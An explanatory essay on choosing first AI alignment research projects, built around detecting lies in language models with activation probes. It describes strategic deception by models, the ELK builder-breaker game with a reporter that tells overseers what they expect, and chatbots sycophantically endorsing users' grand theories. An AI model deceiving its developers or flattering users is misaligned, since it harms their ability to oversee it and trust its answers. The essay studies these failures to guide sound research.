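# How newcomers to AI alignment choose a first research project: too grand, or irrelevant to safety

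## What makes a first alignment project well or badly chosen?

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Newcomers to alignment research are mainly students, software engineers, academics from other fields, and fellows in short training programs. Engineers and undergraduates have usually never had to choose a research problem, while academics have done so in fields whose standards for a good problem may not apply to alignment.

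Most of them also have a fixed end date, set by a summer, a term, a grant of a few months, or a fellowship such as MATS, which lasts about twelve weeks. A poor choice can use up much of that time. *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (Alon, 2009) describes a rule from Alon's biology laboratory at the Weizmann Institute of Science: new students and postdocs may not commit to a problem until they have spent three months reading, discussing and planning. Following that rule would take up the whole of a twelve-week fellowship and leave no time to produce results. Alon also warns that a typical project takes years even when it looks doable in months. Someone with twelve weeks therefore has to choose quickly, and may not have time to start again on a different project.

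Alignment researchers use a few specialized terms when they judge a project. A threat model is a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. A theory of impact, which many programs call a theory of change, states the steps by which a research result would reduce that risk. Research taste is judgment, built by experience, about which questions and approaches will prove worthwhile. Newcomers have had little chance to develop research taste, so they need tests that don't require it.

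It also helps to distinguish between a topic, a question and a project. "Lie detection in language models" is a topic. A question is narrower and has more than one possible answer. A project adds a method, the data and computing power to carry it out, a time frame, and some idea of what each possible answer would imply. People easily mistake a topic for a project because a topic can supply weeks of reading.

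### Two tests

Two largely independent tests help distinguish a well-chosen first project from a badly chosen one. The first-step test is whether the researcher can soon take a first step, with the skills and equipment they already have, and learn something from it. The decision test is whether the answer would change what some identifiable person or group does, such as a team at an AI company choosing how to monitor its models, or another researcher deciding what to work on for the next year.

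*11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) lists questions that Dane Sherburn, a scholar in SERI-MATS (now MATS), asked himself, including versions of both. Several concern the first step. He asked whether feedback would arrive within the first week, or even the first day, and whether he could use existing models instead of slow training runs, making experiments ten to a hundred times faster. He also asked whether the project fit the time he was really willing to give it, and how hard it would be to leave if it went badly. On the decision side, he wanted a believable account of how the project would lower existential risk from AI or, better, an estimate of how much.

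He also imagines the possible results and asks whether any of them would change his mind, or whether he already knows what he will find. This question matters to both tests. An experiment with a foregone result can be very easy to run, but it fails the first-step test because the researcher learns nothing from it, and nobody else will act on it either.

One reader of the list asked for an example of a believable story, but no one in the thread gave one. The request was fair, because both tests are hard to use without examples.

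### One interest, three projects

Suppose a newcomer wants to detect when a language model lies, meaning that it says something it believes to be false rather than making an honest mistake. Whether language models have beliefs in the full sense is disputed, and the dispute affects the experiments. The threat motivating the project is strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. The serious case is a system that behaves helpfully during testing and turns against its developers after release.

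The usual tool is a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, at every layer of the network and for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. The commonest kind, the linear probe, is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the network, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher collects responses labelled honest or dishonest, runs the model over them, records h for each, and fits w and b so that dishonest responses score high. Training the probe does not change the language model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) takes h from the middle layer, at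 the last token of the response's content. Probes are attractive because they might catch a lie even when the response reads as honest.

"Solve deceptive AI" is too grand for a first project. A solution would change what every developer does, but a newcomer would have no experiment to run on the first day. Even a modest experiment on strategic deception needs examples that someone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks them.

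An example of a project that is irrelevant to safety is raising a probe's accuracy on a standard truthfulness dataset by less than a percentage point. It is easy to start because the data are public, the classifier is simple, and the first score comes quickly. But one such dataset, which Hollinsworth and colleagues use to train detectors, has only 612 simple factual statements. A gain that small would mean classifying at most six more of them correctly, which probably wouldn't change what anyone does.

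A slightly higher score on the original data may only mean that a probe more closely tracks something other than truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight existing probes on three tests in which truth conflicted with a property that usually accompanies it. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Every probe failed at least one test, and many turned out to track properties such as obedience to instructions or the probability of the response.

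The well-scoped version tests whether a probe trained on lies the model was told to tell also detects lies it tells without being told to, and whether the probe works better than reading the output. A newcomer can start on this at once, since prompting a model is enough to produce as many instructed lies as the project needs. The results would also help a developer decide whether to use probes as monitors. If detection carries over, the developer can train the probe on instructed lies, which are easy to produce. If it does not, the developer has to collect examples of uninstructed lies or drop the idea. If reading the output works just as well, the only remaining reason to use the probe is lower cost.

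With a fourth project added, the combinations look like this.

| | The answer would change what someone does | The answer would change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The author can take a first step and learn from it** | Test whether a probe trained on instructed lies detects spontaneous ones, and compare it with reading the output | Raise a probe's accuracy on a standard truthfulness dataset by under a point |
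| **The author has no such first step** | "Solve deceptive AI" | Design and train a new kind of language model from scratch, in order to gain the same fraction of a point |

A first project that is too grand isn't feasible, and one that is irrelevant to safety is of little interest. Some projects fail on both counts. Alon thinks that many projects in science are both difficult and of low interest, partly because scientists take "hard" to mean "good". A newcomer who senses that a small benchmark gain matters little, and responds by making the method more elaborate, ends up with such a project.

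### What the well-scoped version can deliver

Luikham (2026) tried a good part of this on a small scale in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Luikham, an independent researcher, used a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, hosted by an outside service. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, generated the prompts, each of which contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about the fact. In one set, the prompts included an instruction to be honest or to deceive. In the other, they had no such instruction, only a scenario with an incentive to deceive, and a third language model judged which responses were deceptive.

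A probe trained on spontaneous lies detected other spontaneous lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.934 (the average of its accuracy on honest and deceptive responses, so guessing gives 0.5). The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 0.893 on spontaneous ones, so most of the ability carried over, with some loss. There was almost no loss in the other direction, where probes trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.980 on instructed ones. Performance was much worse when the probe also had to distinguish fabrication from omission. After training on instructed examples, it correctly identified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of omissions.

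A developer could use this result, which suggests that instructed lies are tolerable training data for a simple alarm and bad training data for anything that must make finer distinctions. But the result covers only one model, the scenarios came from another AI system, and the judge agreed with a human rater only 82 to 85 percent of the time, so a gap of four points between two probes looks fairly fragile.

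Smith and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a model that "lies" inside an invented scenario may be playing a part without any intent to deceive. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro role-play prompts from a benchmark of model honesty and asked what job the person behind each prompt probably had. It guessed AI safety or machine-learning researcher extremely often. Luikham's spontaneous lies also come from constructed scenarios, so the objection applies to them too. I still would not call the question badly chosen, but the answer supports a weaker conclusion than its wording suggests.

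Luikham's main results also compare probes with each other, which leaves the second part of the question open. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier comparisons between probes and text-reading monitors as having mixed results. It also sets up a case in which two models each deny having a particular hidden goal and only one is lying, so no one could tell which from the output alone. Adding a plain text-reading baseline to a study like Luikham's would be a modest project for a newcomer, and people working on monitoring would have a reason to look at it.

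### Problem choice in other sciences

The two tests also apply in other fields. Alon, writing for biologists, plots problems by feasibility and interest. Feasibility is how hard a problem is, measured, for example, by the expected time to finish, and it depends on the researcher's skills and the laboratory's technology. Interest is the expected gain in knowledge. He rules out any problem that is both harder and less interesting than another. Among the rest, he says, the right choice depends on career stage. He advises beginning graduate students to start with an easy problem, which gives quick encouragement, and to choose a more interesting one second. A new head of a laboratory, with ten years to spend and students to train, may want a grand challenge that divides into many good smaller projects.

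Whether a project passes the first-step test depends on who is doing it. "Solve deceptive AI" is not necessarily a bad aim for everyone, because a senior researcher with a team may be able to find a first step toward it when a newcomer cannot.

Alon's second axis, interest, differs from the decision test. He considers interest subjective and personal, and suggests asking which problem one would work on if one were the only person on earth. No project could then pass the decision test, because there would be nobody else to act on the answer. Alignment research has a purpose beyond satisfying the researcher's curiosity, and curiosity alone cannot show that a project serves that purpose. Curiosity still matters, since a bored researcher is unlikely to do good work, and Sherburn's list includes excitement.

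Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, published a paper in *Cell* in April 2024 on how to choose research problems. Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024) gives a simplified account of his framework. Fischbach says scientists treat good taste in problems as a rare trait, and he wanted to know how to teach it to people who don't know how to start. His list of traps includes choosing a problem because it is easy and specializing until the problem is no longer useful. A project that is irrelevant to safety can fall into both. He also describes a person interested in artificial intelligence and climate change who combines the two, even though AI may be the wrong tool for that climate problem. A newcomer to alignment who has just learned to train probes and looks for something to probe runs the same risk.

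The first-step test requires only that the first step be possible and informative, so it doesn't conflict with Fischbach's claim that a project that is sure to succeed is not worth doing. Luikham could not have known in advance whether his probes would transfer, and either result would have taught him something.

Alon and Fischbach both speak from experience with their own students. Alon offers no data for his three-month rule, and the main evidence in the Stanford account is that Fischbach's students value the slower process.

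### When the aim is to learn

A first project may instead be meant to teach its author how to do research. Alon's advice to beginners is based on this purpose, and people who write about learning research often divide it into stages, with basic skills early and the choice of important problems later. The decision test is looser for such a project. The author is the person whose actions should change, and should finish the project able to do something new.

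A project chosen for practice doesn't have to be relevant to safety, but its author should be able to name the skill it teaches, tell within days whether they are learning it, and say when the exercise ends. Improving a truth probe's accuracy by a fraction of a point is a reasonable two-week project. It teaches a newcomer to extract activations, fit a probe and keep test data separate, and with luck they discover that the probe is detecting something other than truth. It is a bad choice if it takes up a twelve-week fellowship and is then presented as a contribution to safety. Practice is a much weaker justification for a project that is too grand, because an author with no first step gets little practice at research.

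## Why do attempts to solve the whole alignment problem stall?

Someone who sets out to "solve deceptive AI" usually writes a plan and keeps adding to it, but gets no feedback on whether the plan is improving.

A newcomer might propose training a checker AI to detect deception by another AI, which may act only when the checker approves. The plan is meant to cover every AI system, including ones that don't exist yet, so no observation counts against it or gives the newcomer a reason to change it. If the checker misses half the lies in a test on a current model, a better checker might catch them. Even if it catches every lie, a more capable system might lie more skilfully.

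The plan is this hard to refute because it is worded as though someone already knew how to do the hard part, which is to "check" a system more capable than themselves for deception. Anyone who could say how to do that would already have solved much of the problem. The rest of the plan is fairly ordinary engineering.

The author also gets very little feedback. In a narrow project, something usually breaks within days and shows the author what to fix or rethink, but nothing breaks in a plan to solve the whole problem. Colleagues can't help much, because they have to guess what "check" means before they can object, and the author can answer each objection by choosing another meaning. So the author works on things where effort produces visible progress, such as the diagrams, the terminology and the number of components, and months later the document is much longer but still doesn't define "check".

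### What "train an AI to align AI" leaves open

The one-sentence plan is a version of a common proposal to train an AI to help align AI. Writing the plan out in full reveals several unsolved research questions.

One problem with a plan to train a checker to detect deception is where the training examples come from. People can label the deception they recognize, but nobody has reliable labels for the cases people can't follow, which matter most. The checker would have to generalize from easy cases to hard ones, and the plan gives no reason to expect it to do so correctly. If raters reward the criticisms they find convincing, training also favours convincing criticisms over correct ones.

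The checker is also an AI system, and the author needs a reason to trust it that doesn't involve a third AI. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls this the obvious concern about using AI systems to extend human understanding. It mentions several proposals for avoiding the problem, such as debate and iterated amplification. Very roughly, these proposals train assistants only on tasks that can be broken into smaller and smaller subtasks, until a person can judge the smallest directly. The report says the proposals are not fully specified and that there may be no workable way to train such assistants safely.

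Christiano and colleagues then argue that even if all of this works, the assistants would have to teach people everything relevant that the stronger system has learned, which might take far more computing power than training that system did. For example, a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does could well take much more computing power to train than a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the computing power needed for training, since developers have strong incentives to build whatever works best.

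An AI assistant may be unable to do alignment research until it is capable enough to be dangerous. A method that works on human-level AI may also stop working soon after AI reaches that level, before anyone has time to develop another.

### The same few first ideas

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who was training about a dozen people in MATS that summer, wrote in 2022 that most newcomers arrive with the same few bad ideas. He guessed that about 75 percent of those from machine learning first suggest some form of AI-assisted alignment, such as using an AI to interpret another AI's internals, point out problems in its plans, or help design an aligned system. People who know less of the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. More theoretical newcomers often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which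 a system infers what a person wants from their actions, or its cooperative variant, in which the system and the person work together toward a goal that only the person knows. Wentworth himself started with a version of the cooperative variant.

He also guessed that most newcomers take about five years to get from that first idea to working on something plausibly useful.

These are one researcher's impressions, which Wentworth himself called highly subjective and tentative. He gave no count behind the 75 percent and said the five years rested on very limited data. The five-year figure also depends on his view of what is useful. He counts AI-assisted alignment among the bad ideas, so someone who spent those five years making steady progress on it might never count as useful by his standard. The claim that first ideas recur is easier to believe than either number, and it matters more to his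 argument that funding everyone who wants to try makes much less sense if most of them try the same thing.

One reader replied that the ideas were all reasonable directions, though nobody knew how to make them work. The mistake, in this reader's view, was to present "entire research topics unto themselves" as solutions. Another commenter had reached the same conclusion about their own ideas after someone at a conference argued against those ideas as Wentworth would have.

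The reply has held up better than Wentworth's label. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher, and although it disbanded the team within a year, AI companies now pursue AI-assisted alignment research seriously. The approach still may not succeed, since the questions above remain open. A newcomer who proposed the idea in 2022 would also have needed to pick one question out of it to have a project. One such question is whether a model's criticisms help people find errors planted in code. A company can ask a group to measure this, and the group can start next week. A newcomer could do the same on a smaller scale.

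### Builder and breaker

Whoever proposes a grand plan has to look for ways it could fail, because they won't show up on their own. Christiano and colleagues describe a way to do this on paper, as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a case where it would fail.

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers can't see for themselves. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that the most common approach is some variation on asking the model what it thinks, and that nobody has a sure way to find out what a model knows that people don't. Lie detection has the same difficulty.

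ARC's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted pictures look good. Some pictures look good only because somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the swap or the tampering in some form to predict the picture.

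The builder first proposes adding a "reporter" to the predictor and training it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. The training uses only scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. The breaker offers a test case in which the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets (networks of linked variables), but with different variables. The builder then says the reporter ought to learn to translate the predictor's variables into the human's.

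Next, the breaker describes what the reporter might learn instead. It could learn to predict what a person would conclude from watching the video, and give that as its answer. In simple scenes, this reporter and the honest one give identical answers, so they score the same in training, and nothing ensures that training will produce the honest one. Their answers differ only when a theft is too clever for people to see. The builder can then argue that the breaker's case is implausible. If that fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

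To win, the breaker must describe a case where the model gives a clearly wrong answer to a plain question, even though it understands the question and knows the right answer. The case doesn't have to be likely, because ARC is looking for methods that work even in the worst case.

In the next round, the builder has one person operate the vault and try to fool the others, so that the labels come from someone who knows what happened. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It would spot any trick a person could devise but miss one that exploits physics people don't understand. After a few rounds, the builder still has no solution but knows much more precisely what is missing. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to try, reported that ARC could describe a failure case for every strategy it had thought of so far.

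The game works just as well on a lie detector. Suppose the builder proposes training a probe on lies a model was told to tell, then blocking any response that scores above a threshold. The breaker points out that every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, and no honest answer does. A probe that detected only the instruction would do as well in training as one that detected lying, but it would miss any lie the model told without being told to.

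This objection is not far-fetched, since von Klinski and colleagues found existing probes that tracked obedience to instructions. Luikham's probes mostly carried over to spontaneous lies, which is more encouraging for the builder. Suppose the builder accepts the objection and adds training examples of lies told without an instruction and honest answers given despite an instruction to lie, so that instruction and dishonesty no longer go together.

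The breaker next questions the labels. The labellers had to know the truth to decide which of the uninstructed answers were lies. If the model repeats a falsehood that the labellers believe, they mark the answer as honest, even if the model's activations contain the correct answer. A probe that tracks what the labellers would call a lie therefore fits every label but misses the lies people most need help detecting. This is the same failure as the vault reporter that outputs what people would have concluded anyway.

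After two rounds of objections, which might take an afternoon, the newcomer has gone from "solve deceptive AI" to a first experiment. They can have a weak labeller, such as a small model without the answer key, label the training examples, and train the probe on those labels. Then they can check whether the probe agrees with the labeller or with the answer key on new examples that the labeller would get wrong.

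The game can also lead people to abandon good ideas too early. One commenter on Wentworth's post worried that people drop ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when perhaps no idea is. Wentworth replied that what matters is how broadly a failure generalizes. He said newcomers often protest that a particular failure is unlikely without considering what other failures it implies. In the lie-detection example, the probe that detects instructions matters mainly because anything else correlated with the labels could cause the same kind of failure.

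Another commenter feared that a newcomer who hears an experienced person dismiss one idea after another will never discover that one of the dismissals is wrong. That seems a real danger. Wentworth answered that people should play the game with peers, whose judgment they won't hesitate to question, and learn to find the holes in their own plans.

### Inherited frames

Newcomers sometimes take the phrase that hides the hard part from the literature. Writers on alignment often divide the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, which means making sure that the trained system pursues that objective. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* describes people who hear about this division, or hear that inner alignment is the most important problem, and start trying to solve it without realizing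 that the division is only one model of the problem.

"Solve inner alignment" has no first step, just like "solve alignment", though it can feel like a project because it sounds narrower and comes with a reading list. Someone interested in lie detection could spend weeks deciding whether a deceptive answer is an outer failure (raters rewarded convincing falsehoods) or an inner one (the model acquired a goal of its own). They don't need to settle this to test a probe on spontaneous lies. The distinction becomes useful when it affects a choice, such as whether to hire better raters or change the training method.

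Newcomers can quickly check a project by restating it without borrowed terms such as "inner alignment." Removing the term from "Make progress on inner alignment" often leaves no clear task, while "Find out whether this probe detects spontaneous lies" doesn't need a borrowed term.

The same list of traps includes advice that newcomers write down their naive hypotheses before reading everything, because other people's frames are harder to ignore afterwards. But people who haven't read much are also likely to reinvent the ideas on Wentworth's list. Builder and breaker doesn't offer much protection either when both players have learned the same frame. One reader of Wentworth's post suspected that alignment research had suffered on average because too many people had learned to think in a crude version of the concepts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders.

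The list also recommends trying to solve the whole alignment problem as an exercise. A few friends propose solutions, find their flaws and patch them, without expecting good results. They learn which obstacles every proposal runs into, and can stop after a few days. There is a separate dispute about whether some researchers should work on the core problem for much longer.

### Grand theories written with chatbots

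Chatbots have made grand plans much quicker to write, and many of these plans end up on LessWrong, a forum that hosts a good deal of alignment research and discussion. In mid-2025 Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that the site was getting 10 to 20 new users a day who claimed to have discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a language model. Another moderator's table showed an average closer to 8 a day, up from less than 1 in earlier periods.

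The figures are weak evidence of how many newcomers to alignment do this. One user spent 20 minutes asking chatbots where to post such material, and all of them included LessWrong in their suggestions. The people who submit these posts may also have little in common with fellows in a program like MATS.

Many of the theories are about alignment. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), a post written for these users, lists a new framework for AI alignment, "often involving evolution or recursion", among the typical signs. According to the post, the chatbot goes along because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, so the models become very good at inferring what a particular user would like to hear. Someone who writes like a serious researcher close to a breakthrough gets the replies that such a researcher would enjoy. The post says this enthusiasm is unrelated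 to the quality of the idea. Asking for brutal honesty doesn't help, because the chatbot then criticizes everything, which is equally uninformative.

The plan has never been tested, and its author treats the chatbot's agreement as a test. The chatbot approves the plan, supplies some equations, and resolves any doubt the author raises. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025) warns that it may even treat the doubt as a sign that the theory is valid. The author then feels that the plan has survived an objection, although the conversation was always likely to end that way. In ARC's terms, the author and the chatbot are both builders, and there is no breaker looking for ways the plan could fail.

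eggsyntax suggests a check in three steps. The author first gives the work to a different model, with memory switched off and no hint of who wrote it, having decided beforehand how much weight to put on the answer. Next comes a specific hypothesis, a public record of what it predicts, and an experiment that could prove it wrong. Only then should the author write the shortest possible version and ask people for feedback.

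*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* gives less reason to trust a chatbot's critique, since it reports that chatbots call almost anything coherent good. That judgment was about mid-2025 models, and newer ones may be better critics. But even an excellent critic can only assess what is written. The experiment matters more, because its result doesn't depend on how well the newcomer or the chatbot argues.

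One commenter thought eggsyntax's second step set an unrealistic standard, since scientists also do good work by collecting observations, building equipment or explaining existing results. The commenter would ask instead whether the author knows the state of the art and has worked to make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the stricter advice, expecting people fooled by a chatbot to assume that any exception applied to them. This worry is plausible, since another reader recognized their own project in eggsyntax's list of warning signs and felt crushed, but then half-convinced themselves that the post didn't apply and carried on. They wrote to experts and never heard back.

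Authors in this position now find it harder to get read on LessWrong as well. LessWrong doesn't allow first-time writers to include any AI-written text in their submissions. In 2026 *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* tightened the rules for established users too. They must put a model's output in labelled blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high on its detector for AI-written text. The policy's main reason is that such text misinforms readers about what the author believes. An author asked why they are so confident of a claim may reread it and find that they aren't. They will also struggle to fix the argument when someone finds a flaw in it.

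LessWrong's moderators say in a standard rejection notice that they don't have time to review every AI essay thoroughly. They recommend writing a short post built on the strongest argument, which is good advice for anyone with a grand plan. The filtering is understandable given the volume, but it means the people best able to find the flaws in a chatbot-assisted theory will probably never read it.

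About eight months after the first note, Raemon reported far fewer posts about awakened chatbots. More submissions now came from people who had spent months running machine-learning experiments with a chatbot, for example disabling parts of a model to see how its behavior changed. These submissions looked plausible at a glance, and the moderators disagreed about a couple of them. The people who wrote them had found a first step but usually didn't explain why the result should interest anyone.

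## How can competent machine-learning work have no bearing on safety?

The people who sent LessWrong months of experiments run with a chatbot had code and results, but usually couldn't say who should care about them. Trained machine-learning researchers can end up in the same position, often by making a series of choices that each seem sensible.

An engineer who can already train probes might pick a public truthfulness dataset and try to raise a probe's accuracy on it because other people report accuracy. They don't need a reason for the work until they write the introduction, when they add a paragraph about AI systems that deceive their developers, too late to influence the experiments. An engineer who had started from deception might have noticed that the false statements in the dataset aren't attempts to deceive, and looked for other data. A warning sign is that the author could replace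 the safety paragraph with one about customer service without changing any experiments.

Other people may not notice either. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for presenting capability gains as safety gains, and describes several ways it happens. Companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants write what they think funders want to read. People also tend to accept work as safety research because it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. A newcomer's work in a safety fellowship is labeled safety research from the start, whatever the project.

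### Four ways to lose the link

**The metric does not track the risk.** R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of records that really are unsafe, which gives

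F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the constant program scores 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this beats five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones somewhat. A newcomer could raise the score of any of those five just by making it flag more records as unsafe. Here a better metric, such as balanced accuracy, is enough to fix the project, because it gives the constant program 0.5, the same as guessing.

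**Ordinary commercial progress will solve the problem.** Customers complain when a chatbot gets facts wrong, so developers already work hard on factual accuracy. A newcomer who spends a summer making a small model slightly more accurate may find that the next release does better without their method. The problem was real, but the work made no difference to the outcome, and a different metric wouldn't have changed that. The newcomer needs a problem that developers neglect, or one that gets worse as models improve.

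**The result does not carry over to the systems that matter.** AdvGLUE takes standard language tasks and adds typos, paraphrases and other distortions, which its makers optimized to fool BERT, a language model from 2018. Ren and colleagues found that, on much later chat models, AdvGLUE scores correlated with general capability about as closely as scores on the undistorted tasks did, so the distortions added little to what the original tasks already measured. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has a similar concern about experiments on very small models such as GPT-2 Small, whose quirks may not appear in the most advanced systems. The team doesn't rule such projects out, but it wants a stronger case for why they matter.

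**Nobody would use the result.** A lie detector can work on a current model and still go unused because it is too expensive to run on every conversation. DeepMind's team has found that each added piece of a method brings another setting to tune and another place for bugs, and thinks that people don't adopt methods that are too complicated. A newcomer can sometimes find out in advance that a result would go unused by asking someone who runs a monitoring system what they would do with it.

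### Testing whether a safety score measures capability

Researchers can partly check for the first two problems by measuring how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlate with models' general capabilities, as Ren and colleagues proposed in 2024.

They began with a table of results, B, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the 12 benchmarks that separates the models most. This list of weights is the first principal component, PC₁, and the capability score of model i is its weighted total:

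Capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the total works as an overall grade. It captured 70.8 percent of the variance in the table for the 26 chat models in the study. For example, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen-1.5 model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

The last step compares the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. The measure is the Spearman correlation, which without ties is

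ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If five models rank the same on both lists except that two neighbours change places, Σdᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

These were some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
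|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 0.812 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| GCG jailbreaks | Resisting attack text found by automated search | −0.284 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
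| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.875 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, and scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 0.815. Ranking models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, gave similar results for most of the safety benchmarks.

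The TruthfulQA figure means that the more capable models in the study tended strongly to score higher. A developer could therefore expect to raise the score by training a bigger model, so a higher score alone is poor evidence of safety work. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by the same team, advises safety researchers to leave such properties to capabilities researchers and to choose problems that more capable models will still have.

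A high correlation doesn't show that a property is unimportant, or that every experiment using the benchmark is pointless. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, shows why. If a model states confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, its expected Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Two perfectly calibrated models that are right 60 and 95 percent of the time get Brier scores of 0.24 and about 0.05, so the second looks much better calibrated even though it is only more accurate. Across the chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while an error measure based on the first term alone correlated at 0.201. But a researcher who compares two calibration methods on one model, with accuracy unchanged, can use the Brier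 score without this problem.

Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed can help, but they expect people to stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. They point to image recognition, where researchers drifted away from metrics that controlled for capability. That is a good reason to be careful about public leaderboards, but it matters less for a newcomer's own project, because the newcomer decides which models to compare.

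The same question comes up with QuALITY, which researchers use to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people don't fully understand. An experiment might measure how much a debate between two models helps a judge who hasn't read the text choose the right answer. The 0.888 correlation in the table doesn't measure that. Ren and colleagues are more skeptical, and say that many methods developed on such datasets are repackaged ways of improving capability. A newcomer working on oversight should be ready to answer that charge, but the correlation alone doesn't settle it.

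A low correlation is weaker evidence still, since a benchmark that assigned random scores would also have one. A strongly negative correlation can also be unsurprising. WMDP counts correct answers about hazardous subjects against a model, so more knowledgeable models are bound to do worse. And a newcomer can't use any of these figures to determine whether a result will apply to later systems or whether anyone would use it.

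### Later uses and replies

Developers have long since replaced the models in the 2024 study, so the correlations may have changed. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* warned that this could happen. TruthfulQA scores had correlated less with capability among weaker models, and the post predicted that sycophancy would also become more closely correlated with it. One reader also pointed out that a correlation doesn't show the size of a change. If every model scores between 70 and 71, the ranking may match capability perfectly, but the improvement would be too small for a company to advertise.

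Several of the same researchers used the idea to design a new benchmark. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by first asking a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then giving it a reason to say something false about the same fact. It counts a lie only when the model contradicts its own belief, not when the model is simply mistaken. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.873 and with honesty at −0.599. A newcomer interested in lie detection would learn that, at least among these models, scale alone was not producing honesty.

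*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 benchmarks with 53 models and partly supported the original finding. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, some of them negatively. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong, when the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The main patterns held for models released before and after October 2024.

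But Desai and colleagues also found that they could predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models better from whether a language model graded the answers than from whether the benchmarks were about the same concept. Two benchmarks can therefore agree because of how researchers score them. Weak correlations among safety benchmarks also don't prove that the benchmarks are bad, since a concept like bias may have several parts that don't correlate with each other.

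The capability score may reflect more than one ability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first component explains 79.4 percent of the variance in its benchmark scores, and notes that several abilities improving together would fit this pattern as well as a single ability would. This hardly matters for whether commercial progress will raise a safety score, but it matters for any claim that the benchmark measures only "capability".

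Newcomers who want to run the test themselves need plenty of models. Wang and colleagues correlated one R-Judge measure, the share of safe records a model recognizes as safe, with a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.85 across their first nine models and 0.16 across twenty. The choice of metric also mattered a great deal, since R-Judge's F1 score correlated with the same knowledge test at 0.76 across those twenty models. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so someone with a new benchmark can run it on some of those models and compare the rankings with fairly little effort.

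### Google DeepMind's change of course

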